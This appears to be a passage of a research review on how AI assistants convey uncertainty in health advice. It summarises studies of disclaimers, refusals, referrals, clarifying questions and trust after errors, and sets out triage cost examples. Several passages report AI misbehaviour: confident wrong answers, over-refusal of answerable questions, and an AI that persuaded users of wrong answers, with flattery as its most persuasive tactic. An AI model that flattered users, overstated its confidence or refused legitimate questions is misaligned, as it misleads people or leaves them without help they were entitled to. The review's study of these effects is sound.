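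Changing where a disclaimer appears may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short passages of advice with a disclaimer at the top, in bold at the end, in ordinary type at the end, or with no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect on how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. But this is weak evidence, because people were evidently poor judges of what had influenced them. Even when there was no disclaimer, they rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5.

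### What decides whether a disclaimer appears

Whether an assistant adds a disclaimer depends heavily on the model and the subject. Disclaimers would be informative if assistants attached them mainly to doubtful answers.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions, based on what patients search for online, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted statements that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 alone, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but disclaimers had nearly disappeared from the newest models.

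Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, to 1.05% in 2025. That figure looks like a mistake, because their results for the individual 2025 models average about 10%. Nearly all of those disclaimers came from one model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included them in 69% of its answers about chest X-rays.

Newer models still vary widely in how often they include disclaimers. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models on 19 descriptions of people with mental health problems, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the person affected. A language model then coded the 35,055 answers. Of the answers to relatives and patients, 14% included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified. But 21 of the 41 models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus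 did so in 91%. All the models received the same cases, so whether a user sees a disclaimer depends mostly on which model they chose.

The frequency of disclaimers also depends on the subject, but riskier subjects don't always get more of them. Across all the models that Sharma and colleagues tested, disclaimers appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment but only 2.5% of those about the safety and interactions of medicines, where a mistake can do direct harm. With images, disclaimers matched the risk more closely. GPT-4 Turbo (2023) attached one to 52% of its answers about the most suspicious mammograms, compared with 34% for mammograms overall. Disclaimers that appear more often when the risk is higher can be useful, but they don't help users distinguish a wrong answer about a suspicious mammogram from a right one.

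Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. A disclaimer that always appears would have the same weakness as a standing notice, so most of its value would have to come from adapting it to the case.

Referrals have become nearly universal in answers to lay users. According to Flathers and colleagues, 95% of answers to relatives and patients advised seeing a professional, compared with 66% of answers to clinicians. The true shares may be lower, because the language model that labelled the answers identified such advice in 85% of a sample of 200, while human coders identified it in 74%. Two of the 19 descriptions were controls, one of a person grieving three weeks after a spouse's death and one of a person under ordinary stress. Even if these two had accounted for every answer to relatives and patients that lacked a referral, roughly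 half of the answers about them would still have included one. A patient who is always told to "talk to a professional" can't tell from that advice which problems need an appointment.

### Tone, disclaimers and the wish for a second opinion

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to rate 15 short, AI-written chatbot replies about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. The researchers judged ten replies accurate and five inaccurate, without a clinician's help. Eight replies sounded confident and seven tentative, and seven of the 15 carried a disclaimer. The table shows averages of their results for the individual replies, on scales from one to seven.

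| Reply | "The chatbot sounds confident" | "I would follow the advice" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accurate, confident wording | 5.39 | 5.10 |
| Accurate, tentative wording | 5.33 | 5.16 |
| Inaccurate, confident wording | 4.01 | 2.62 |
| Inaccurate, tentative wording | 4.10 | 3.73 |

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, wording made almost no difference to how confident a chatbot's reply seemed, but accuracy made a difference of about 1.3 points, and inaccurate replies scored only around the middle of the scale. These results differ slightly from their conclusion that people generally found the chatbot confident whatever its tone. People may have called a reply confident when they agreed with it. The tentative wording may also have been too mild to notice. One "tentative" reply about the headache began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", and the researchers did not check whether readers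 noticed the difference in tone.

Accuracy also had a large effect on trust, which was two points lower for inaccurate replies (95% interval 1.9 to 2.1). Participants told accurate from inaccurate replies much better than lay readers did with the labetalol answers, probably because some of the errors were blatant. Only 11% thought a reply stating that heartburn is never dangerous was accurate, but 36% accepted the reply that gave eye strain or dehydration as the cause.

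The results for disclaimers are harder to interpret. Between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after replies with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% after replies without one. Denecke and Gabarron describe the association as modest and inconsistent and give no overall effect size. The 41% is also doubtful, because adding the paper's upper limits for neutral and negative responses to it still leaves more than a fifth of participants unaccounted for.

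The design could also have hidden a real effect. Half of the replies without a disclaimer were inaccurate, compared with one of the seven with a disclaimer, and people have good reason to want a second opinion on advice that looks wrong. Among the inaccurate replies, the one with a disclaimer led 89% of people to want a second opinion, and two without a disclaimer each led 88% to want one. The disclaimers also varied. One said the advice did not replace a professional opinion, and another appeared beside an instruction to call emergency services. This study gives little reason to rely on disclaimers, but it doesn't show that they have no effect.

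### Refusals and wrong answers

An assistant that refuses to answer can't mislead the user, but users dislike refusals. For *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans each read replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. One group saw nine right and nine wrong answers. In the other groups, two or four of the 18 replies were refusals, and the rest were half right and half wrong. Some participants saw only "I'm unable to answer that question", while others also saw a reason, either too little information or conflicting information.

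Participants were most satisfied with right answers, then wrong answers, then refusals. On a five-point scale, wrong answers averaged roughly 3 (inferred from the reported differences), and refusals without a reason averaged about 1.2. People preferred wrong answers to refusals even though, on average, they recognised the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. Preference training uses such judgments, so it can teach an assistant to guess instead of refusing, much as it discourages hedges.

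When there were two refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When there were four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. A polite explanation is therefore unlikely to make frequent refusals much more acceptable.

After all 18 questions, participants rated the assistant's competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and their own intention to use it in future. The combined score did not differ significantly between the groups. An occasional refusal may therefore annoy people without putting them off the assistant, although Nahar and colleagues measured only a stated intention, after a session of about 17 minutes. People who strongly disliked uncertainty gave the assistants that refused lower scores, by about 0.4 points out of five. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the people who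 most prefer an assistant that always answers may also be the most likely to be misled by it.

Refusals did not make the remaining answers seem more accurate to users. Nahar and colleagues suggest that users don't automatically take caution as a sign of good judgment. Users were right not to in this experiment, because the assistant refused questions regardless of difficulty, and half of its remaining answers were wrong in every group. An assistant that refused only when it was likely to be wrong would make fewer errors in its other answers, and users might notice this over time.

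### When refusing costs less than answering

Refusals also withhold answers that would have been right. Nahar and colleagues cite a test in which a large version of Llama 3.1 made the fewest errors in the answers it gave, but wrongly refused 57% of answerable questions. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on what users would have done with the doubtful answers and what they do after a refusal.

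The 40 "low" answers in the worked example illustrate this. Of these, 16 are right. Suppose that finding an answer from scratch costs the user $20, and checking the assistant's answer costs $10. As before, a user who guesses is right 35% of the time.

| What happens with the 40 "low" answers | Total cost if an error costs $50 | Total cost if an error costs $500 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The assistant labels them and the user checks them | $400 | $400 |
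| The assistant labels them and the user follows them anyway | $1,200 | $12,000 |
| The assistant refuses and the user finds the answer elsewhere | $800 | $800 |
| The assistant refuses and the user guesses | $1,300 | $13,000 |

A labelled answer is best for users who act on the label, but refusing is better if enough users ignore it. When an error costs $50, refusing is cheaper once more than half of users would follow the doubtful answers anyway. In the medical experiment, participants followed about half of the wrong answers that were hedged, so the choice would be close at $50. When an error costs $500, refusing is cheaper even if only about 3% of users would ignore the label. This supports refusing more readily when a question is about an overdose than when it is about a recipe.

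The last row of the table shows the danger of refusing. A refusal protects only users who then find a better source. Someone who guesses instead does slightly worse than someone who follows the doubtful answer, and someone who turns to a less cautious chatbot may do no better. The benefit of a refusal therefore depends largely on the referral that comes with it.

### What a refusal or referral should contain

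The refusals that Nahar and colleagues tested gave at most a reason, and never a next step. The researchers cite earlier work in which people found brief refusals more frustrating and less useful than more informative ones. "I found conflicting information" helps the user distinguish a disputed question from a gap in the assistant's knowledge, but the user still doesn't know whom to ask or how soon.

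The answers collected by Flathers and colleagues show another omission. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models suggested the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to relatives and 18% of answers to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, 79% of answers recommended it. A patient who doesn't know to ask about medication may therefore be advised to see a doctor without learning the name of a treatment to discuss. There was reason to leave out doses, which need a prescriber, but the name of the drug would have made the appointment more useful.

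A good referral for the labetalol question would state that the assistant can't confirm the dose for this patient. It would name someone who can, such as a pharmacist, and suggest having the prescription and a list of other medicines ready for the call. It would also tell the patient what to do until then, such as taking no more than the prescription label states. The reply can still include anything the assistant can answer reliably, such as what the drug is for.

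Referrals should also make clear how urgently the user needs care. One reply that Denecke and Gabarron tested told a user with chest pain to call emergency services or go to the nearest emergency room immediately. "Consult a healthcare professional" would also have been correct, but a reader could have taken it to mean an appointment next week. If assistants reserve urgent wording for urgent cases, referrals can still be informative even when nearly every answer contains one.

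### Clarifying questions

Some doubt comes from missing facts about the user's situation. An assistant that doesn't know a child's weight can only give a wide range of paracetamol doses or guess. If it asks, it can narrow the range without knowing anything more about paracetamol.

Clarifying questions can't correct errors the model has learned, however. If an assistant always gives the wrong starting dose of labetalol, asking about the patient's age and other medicines may only make the wrong dose look tailored to the patient.

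*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's questions affect how people treat the answer that follows. Its 180 participants each used a chatbot for three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart-lock task, the lock had to be in place within a week. The chatbot might ask whether the participant wanted to install it personally, then follow that preference but recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

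| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time spent reading the answer (seconds) | 81 | 55 |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant. After answering clarifying questions, people were more satisfied and read the answer less carefully. They accepted more good answers and more flawed ones, by similar amounts, so the questions did not help them tell the two apart. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

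People were especially likely to overlook a flaw in something the chatbot had asked about. They accepted 60% of the answers with such a flaw without changing them, compared with 43% when the flaw was in a part that no question had covered. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. People may have felt that the topic was settled once they had discussed it, or they may have looked less closely at a paragraph that visibly reflected their own choice.

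The experiment deliberately gave both groups the same number of flawed answers, so it measured the harm that questions can do but not one of their main benefits. In ordinary use, the facts that users supply in reply should prevent some errors. People accepted 39% of flawed answers without questions and 52% with them. Questions would therefore have to prevent a quarter of all flawed answers (1 − 39 ÷ 52) to keep users from accepting more of them overall. Asking for a child's weight could plausibly achieve that for doses, but asking whether the user prefers tablets or syrup probably would not.

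Medical errors may also be harder to catch than the errors in this experiment, which participants could spot by comparing the answer with a list of requirements on the same screen. In a pilot study, six of 21 people identified a broken requirement, but only one identified a factual error that contradicted the sources.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the assistant should run extra checks on the parts of its answer that it asked the user about, since users will examine those parts less. It could also show which requirements it has checked and which it has only assumed. For example, after asking for a child's weight, an assistant could repeat the weight next to the dose, with the line of the leaflet that covers it. A parent who had typed 41 kg instead of 14 might then notice the mistake.

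## Trust after errors and over repeated use

A user who notices an assistant's mistake will probably read its next answer differently, and a user who is repeatedly told that it is unsure may do the same. Most experiments so far ended before either effect could build up. Both effects matter to the company that runs the assistant, because users who lose trust can switch to a competitor.

### Do people dislike doubt, or only doubtful advisers?

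Psychologists first studied this question with human advisers. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 people used advice to forecast an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. An economist's blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), gives more details. In the first six studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice was always good because it was based on betting odds, and each piece supposedly came from a different person.

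Participants rated advisers who began with "I am not sure but" clearly lower than advisers who spoke confidently. Yet they did not mind uncertainty in the advice itself. They rated "a 57% chance" that a team would win more highly than a flat prediction that it would win, and they were no less likely to follow uncertain advice. The one exception was "probably", which they rated below a flat prediction. Given the choice, more than 80% chose an adviser who gave approximate chances over one who made flat predictions.

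An assistant can apply this result to forecasts by stating the odds without apologising for them, but the result is less useful for the labetalol question. People expect a baseball game to be uncertain, so an adviser who says 57% sounds competent. A starting dose is printed in the leaflet, so an adviser who gives it a 60% chance of being right sounds like someone who hasn't looked it up. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was highly certain. Even people who usually credit advisers for admitting doubt may therefore not do so when the doubt is about a fact that any pharmacist knows.

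A follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), tested what people did with the advice in 12 studies with 17,615 people. Participants made their own predictions, mostly about sports, then saw a forecast, usually from a statistical model. In most of the studies, they chose which of the two to submit for a bonus. Some saw only the model's best guess, such as 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. The range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the model's forecast over their own. This doesn't conflict with the house-price experiments, in which people relied less on wider ranges, because those experiments had no group without a range.

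However, the effect of the range did not depend on how good the advice was. Some participants received random forecasts that were worse than their own guesses, and adding a range did not make them warier of those forecasts. An adviser who adds a range may therefore gain influence without helping people decide better.

### Doubt about public statistics

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperatures. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third instead added a sentence explaining that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants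 rated their trust from one to seven:

| Average trust | Figure alone | With a range | With a sentence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| In the writers of the report | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments combined, the sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 and trust in the source by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers on the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a live story about unemployment. Readers noticed when the rate of 3.9% came with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

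Some loss of trust in the figure is justified, since an uncertain figure is less reliable. But the sentence also made the figure seem more uncertain than the range did (by 0.88 standard deviations compared with 0.43), probably because readers had to imagine how large "somewhat" was. When van der Bles and colleagues used a milder wording, adding only the word "estimated", trust did not fall, but readers didn't see the figure as any more uncertain either, so a hedge that doesn't lower trust may have gone unnoticed.

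The averages also hide differences between people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, in a group of earlier studies, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups about breast screening that the review describes, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information, while women with more education generally wanted patients to see it. If that holds more widely, showing doubt lowers trust most among people who may have the fewest other sources of advice.

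The loss of trust can also extend beyond the figure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number.

These studies are reassuring about numerical ranges, but an assistant is usually unsure in a different way. An unemployment estimate is still roughly right if the true figure lies anywhere within its range, whereas an assistant that is unsure of a dose may be completely wrong. Readers of the statistics also had no decision to make, never learned the true figure and did not have to consider whether to use the same source again.

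People may treat an AI adviser differently from a human one. In one of the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants followed an AI's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time.

### What a few confident errors do

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, followed users' trust over a series of answers. The 297 participants each saw about 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and a confidence percentage. The questions were invented and unanswerable, so participants could judge the answers only by the percentage. For each question, they decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result.

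For the control group, the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Another group saw ten such answers, then five wrong ones with confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more like the first ten. That group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group.

The researchers also varied the number of confident errors. The table shows what happened afterwards, when every group was again seeing ordinary answers:

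| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Total winnings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

A single confident error had no clear effect. After five confident errors, participants' bets did not recover at all by the end, although they could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the control group. They won about a quarter less than the control group, partly because they bet less on judgements that were mostly correct. Each group had only 27 to 39 people, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

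Another group saw five correct answers with stated confidence of only 10% to 40%. These answers reduced bets less than the confident errors did, but reduced winnings almost as much. Participants won 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the confident errors. A company that measured only trust would therefore underestimate the harm from underconfident answers.

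The comparison between the two kinds of mistake isn't entirely fair, because one group saw five wrong answers in a row and the other saw five right ones. Some of the extra damage to trust may come from the errors themselves rather than the confidence attached to them. The study had no group that saw five errors with low confidence, which would have settled this. Warren and colleagues did compare confident and hedged errors in their screenshot experiment, and found that trust fell somewhat less after a hedged error.

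The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. When the AI was confidently wrong only about mathematics or only about trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions about that subject and by 0.53 cents on questions about the other. A user who sees an assistant make a confident mistake about a recipe might become warier of what it says about a medicine, even if it is much more reliable there.

### How people learn what a confidence signal is worth

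Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can adjust to an AI that is consistently overconfident. Their 200 participants each made 50 judgements. Each time, they saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, with a confidence percentage, judged whether the answer was right, and then learned the result. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the percentages related to the AI's accuracy.

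With an overconfident AI, people's correct judgements rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. They rose from 62% to 88% with an underconfident AI, and from 62% to 86% with one that was neither. People had much more trouble when high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Their correct judgements rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of them never learned the pattern well.

The researchers explain the learning with a short formula. If *c* is the confidence shown and *v* is the chance that the user gives the answer of being right, then

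log(*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)),

where *b* is the user's basic trust in the AI and *w* is the weight the user gives to its confidence. Li and Steyvers estimated that people start with an average *b* of 0.60 and an average *w* of 0.69. Someone with those values takes "90%" to mean 89%, "50%" to mean 65% and "30%" to mean 50%. A new user would therefore treat an answer marked 30% as a coin toss, although it is probably wrong.

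When the user learns the outcome *g* (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), *b* changes in proportion to the surprise, *g* − *v*. The weight *w* changes in proportion to the surprise multiplied by log(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)), which is positive for confidence above 50% and negative below it. For a new user with average values, this gives:

| What the user learns | Surprise | Basic trust | Weight given to confidence |
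|---|---:|---|---|
| Wrong at 90% | −0.89 | Falls | Falls |
| Wrong at 30% | −0.50 | Falls less | Rises |
| Right at 30% | +0.50 | Rises | Falls |
| Right at 90% | +0.11 | Rises slightly | Rises |

If the user learns equally fast from each surprise, a confident error lowers basic trust nearly twice as much as a hedged one. The user also learns to ignore the AI's confidence after a confident error, but to take it seriously after a hedged one. A right answer marked 30% raises basic trust but makes the confidence signal less useful. That would explain why, in the earlier experiment, underconfident answers reduced bets less than confident errors did but reduced winnings almost as much. This explanation is tentative, because Li and Steyvers found that people learn at different speeds from right and wrong answers, and their model correctly predicted only 75% of individual judgements.

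Both experiments are much shorter than the use they are meant to represent. The betting game took under seven minutes on average and the dots task about nine. Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that people often use such systems in bursts, and that a gap between uses might weaken strong trust or mistrust. Research on months of ordinary use would be more informative, but the existing research consists mostly of surveys. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), university students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, as did those who knew less about how it works. Good experiences may have built that trust, or students who already trusted it may have used it more.

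### Errors that nobody discovers

The learning formula applies only when users find out whether an answer was right. Many users of real assistants never do, so they have no surprise to learn from.

Jones and colleagues tested how much an AI's earlier accuracy affects whether people follow it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, this was always the right answer for some participants and always the wrong one for others. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how far participants still followed the AI.

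When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, the unhelpful AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and Jones and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two. Five conversations with an AI that was always wrong did not teach people to distrust it. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

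The questions were deliberately hard, and participants in a preliminary test got only 47% right, about what they would get by guessing. The participants are therefore a fair model of lay users with a technical question. But the AI was instructed to argue its case, and the experiment did not vary how much doubt it expressed, so it can't show whether an honest confidence signal would have protected people who received no feedback.

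Users may also overestimate how many errors they would catch. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative survey of how people deal with made-up answers, reports that some participants accepted summaries uncritically although they had said they fully verified what the AI wrote. Surveys also can't count errors that participants never noticed.

### What the provider gains and what the user gains

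Showing doubt hurts a provider immediately. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, and in the trivia quiz by Zhou and colleagues, far more people wanted to work again with the confident agent than with the doubtful one. Confident errors hurt the provider later, and only if users discover them. Gaertig and Simmons cite research in which people preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones when feedback on accuracy was hard to get.

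An invented calculation shows how the provider's interest can differ from the user's. Suppose that hedging an answer costs the provider 1 unit of goodwill, whether or not the answer is right. A confident error costs it 10 units more than a hedged error would, but only if the user discovers it, which happens with probability *d*. If the answer has a 60% chance of being wrong, as the "low" answers in the worked example do, the provider gains from hedging when

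0.6 × *d* × 10 > 1,

which means when users discover more than about 17% of errors. If the answer has only a 10% chance of being wrong, hedging never pays, even if users discover every error.

The user's gain doesn't depend on *d* in this way. In the worked example, where an error costs $50 and a check costs $10, a hedge that leads the user to check a "low" answer saves $20 on average. The user loses the $50 from a wrong answer whether or not anyone traces the loss to the assistant. A patient who takes the wrong dose of labetalol and feels dizzy may blame the illness, and the provider then loses no goodwill. Commercial pressure to show doubt is therefore weakest where users are least able to detect errors, which is where they most need the warning.

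For the same reason, a company can't treat users' preference for an assistant as evidence that it helps them. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, flattering the participant was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. Flattery may make an assistant pleasant to use, but users can't judge from it whether an answer is right.

Better formats can reduce the conflict. Research on human advisers suggests that stating odds or a range for a forecast reduces trust little or not at all. For factual answers, much depends on where the hedges appear. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which hedges placed exactly on an AI's wrong statements cut people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of right statements barely changed (79% and 74%). When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty instead, they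 fell on 29 wrong statements and 13 right ones, and none of the changes in acceptance was statistically significant. A provider with a poor confidence signal would therefore bear the full loss of trust from sounding unsure while helping its users little.

The other way to align the two interests is to raise *d*, so that users learn of more errors. A provider that later finds an answer was wrong could notify everyone who received it. Users would avoid some harm and learn how far to trust the assistant. But judging by the betting experiment, they would also trust it less for a long time, even on other subjects. If only one provider notified users of errors, it would therefore risk losing them to competitors whose errors stayed hidden.

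## Health advice

People with a new symptom often have to decide where to seek care before anyone knows what is wrong. Doctors call this sorting by urgency *triage*. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF in which 41% of adults who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

Triage advice that is not urgent enough (*under-triage*) can delay or prevent life-saving treatment, while advice that is too urgent (*over-triage*) mainly increases the use of health care (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). Triage also depends on what the user reports. A question about the usual starting dose of labetalol contains everything the assistant needs, but someone who reports "a bad headache" may leave out that it came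 on within seconds.

### One headache at 90% confidence

Suppose an assistant is 90% confident that a user has a tension headache, which needs only painkillers. What the user should do depends on which conditions make up the other 10%. The table uses invented numbers for the burden of each visit in money, time and worry, with 1 unit for a doctor's appointment and 10 for a trip to the emergency department. Each total adds the burden of the visit to 10% of the harm that the visit would not prevent.

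| If it is not a tension headache, it is | Harm if the user stays at home | Harm if a doctor sees the user in two days | Total cost of staying at home | Total cost of seeing a doctor in two days | Total cost of going to the emergency department now |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A mild sinus infection | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| An infection that needs treatment this week | 100 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
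| Bleeding around the brain | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 501 | 10 |

With the same 90% confidence, the recommendation is therefore to stay at home in the first case, see a doctor in the second and go to the emergency department in the third. Under the rule for when to check an answer, staying at home would require confidence above 80% in the first case, 99% in the second and 99.9% in the third.

In practice, the other 10% would be a mixture of diagnoses. Even if bleeding made up only one percentage point of it, the emergency department would still be by far the best choice. The user can't learn this from "90% confident", which describes the most likely answer, not the most dangerous one. It seems better to name the danger and the sign that points to it, as in "This is probably a tension headache, but if it reached full strength within a minute, it could be bleeding in the brain, so go to the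 emergency department now."

### Good models, poor results with users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when lay users have to relay the facts. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK each read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

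Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers from the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
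| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. Participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as well as the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

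The models did about 26 percentage points worse in conversation with users than when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. For example, two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

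At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

### Could a confidence statement have helped?

A confidence statement can't make up for a fact the user left out. Perhaps 90% of people who write "I have a bad headache" have nothing serious, so a label of "90% likely to be harmless" would be perfectly calibrated for that message. It would still badly mislead someone who forgot to mention that the headache started suddenly. Low confidence could help indirectly if it prompted the assistant to ask a question.

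The second loss looks easier to reduce, since a percentage next to each condition might have helped people choose. If participants had named a relevant condition every time the model mentioned one, their success rate would have doubled to about 69%. This figure is an upper limit, because no real confidence signal works perfectly.

The scoring may also exaggerate this loss. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a participant who copied down every condition the model suggested would have reached about 69% without any confidence signal. Some participants may have left out a condition because they thought one answer was enough, not because they disbelieved the model.

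The models alone chose the right level of care 56% of the time, so even perfect communication would have raised participants' accuracy only to that figure. The experiment didn't vary how the models expressed doubt, but at least one participant seems to have looked for signs of it, explaining a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

These were 2024 models, and the participants had no symptoms of their own. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but think it is unclear whether people using those models will do better.

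### Symptom checkers and AI interviews

Symptom checkers are apps that ask about a user's symptoms, then suggest possible causes and a level of care. Their accuracy varies widely. The review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* found that average triage accuracy across studies ranged from 26% to 88% for symptom checkers, 58% to 70% for language models and 47% to 62% for laypeople.

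*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Ada, one of the better apps, with ChatGPT. In March 2024, 600 people in Germany with no medical training each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw the result from one of the two systems and chose again.

| Correct choices | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
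|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada improved decisions mainly by showing people that they could look after themselves. ChatGPT made people more cautious, which lowered their accuracy on self-care cases. Neither system's gains on emergencies were statistically significant, because few participants saw an emergency case.

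In separate interviews with 24 people, Kopka and colleagues found that users liked Ada's estimates of how many people with their symptoms had each condition, and missed them in ChatGPT. Other users felt overwhelmed by long lists of possible causes and decided to see a doctor quickly. The trial can't show that the numbers caused Ada's advantage, because the two systems also differed in their advice, layout and wording. The researchers also entered the symptoms themselves, so the trial didn't measure the first loss that Bean and colleagues found, which occurs when users describe their own symptoms.

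*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) addressed that loss in a much larger trial, which randomly assigned 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini. One version let users lead the conversation, as in an ordinary chat. The other four interviewed users before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, asking either standard questions, such as when the symptoms began and how severe they were, or questions the model chose.

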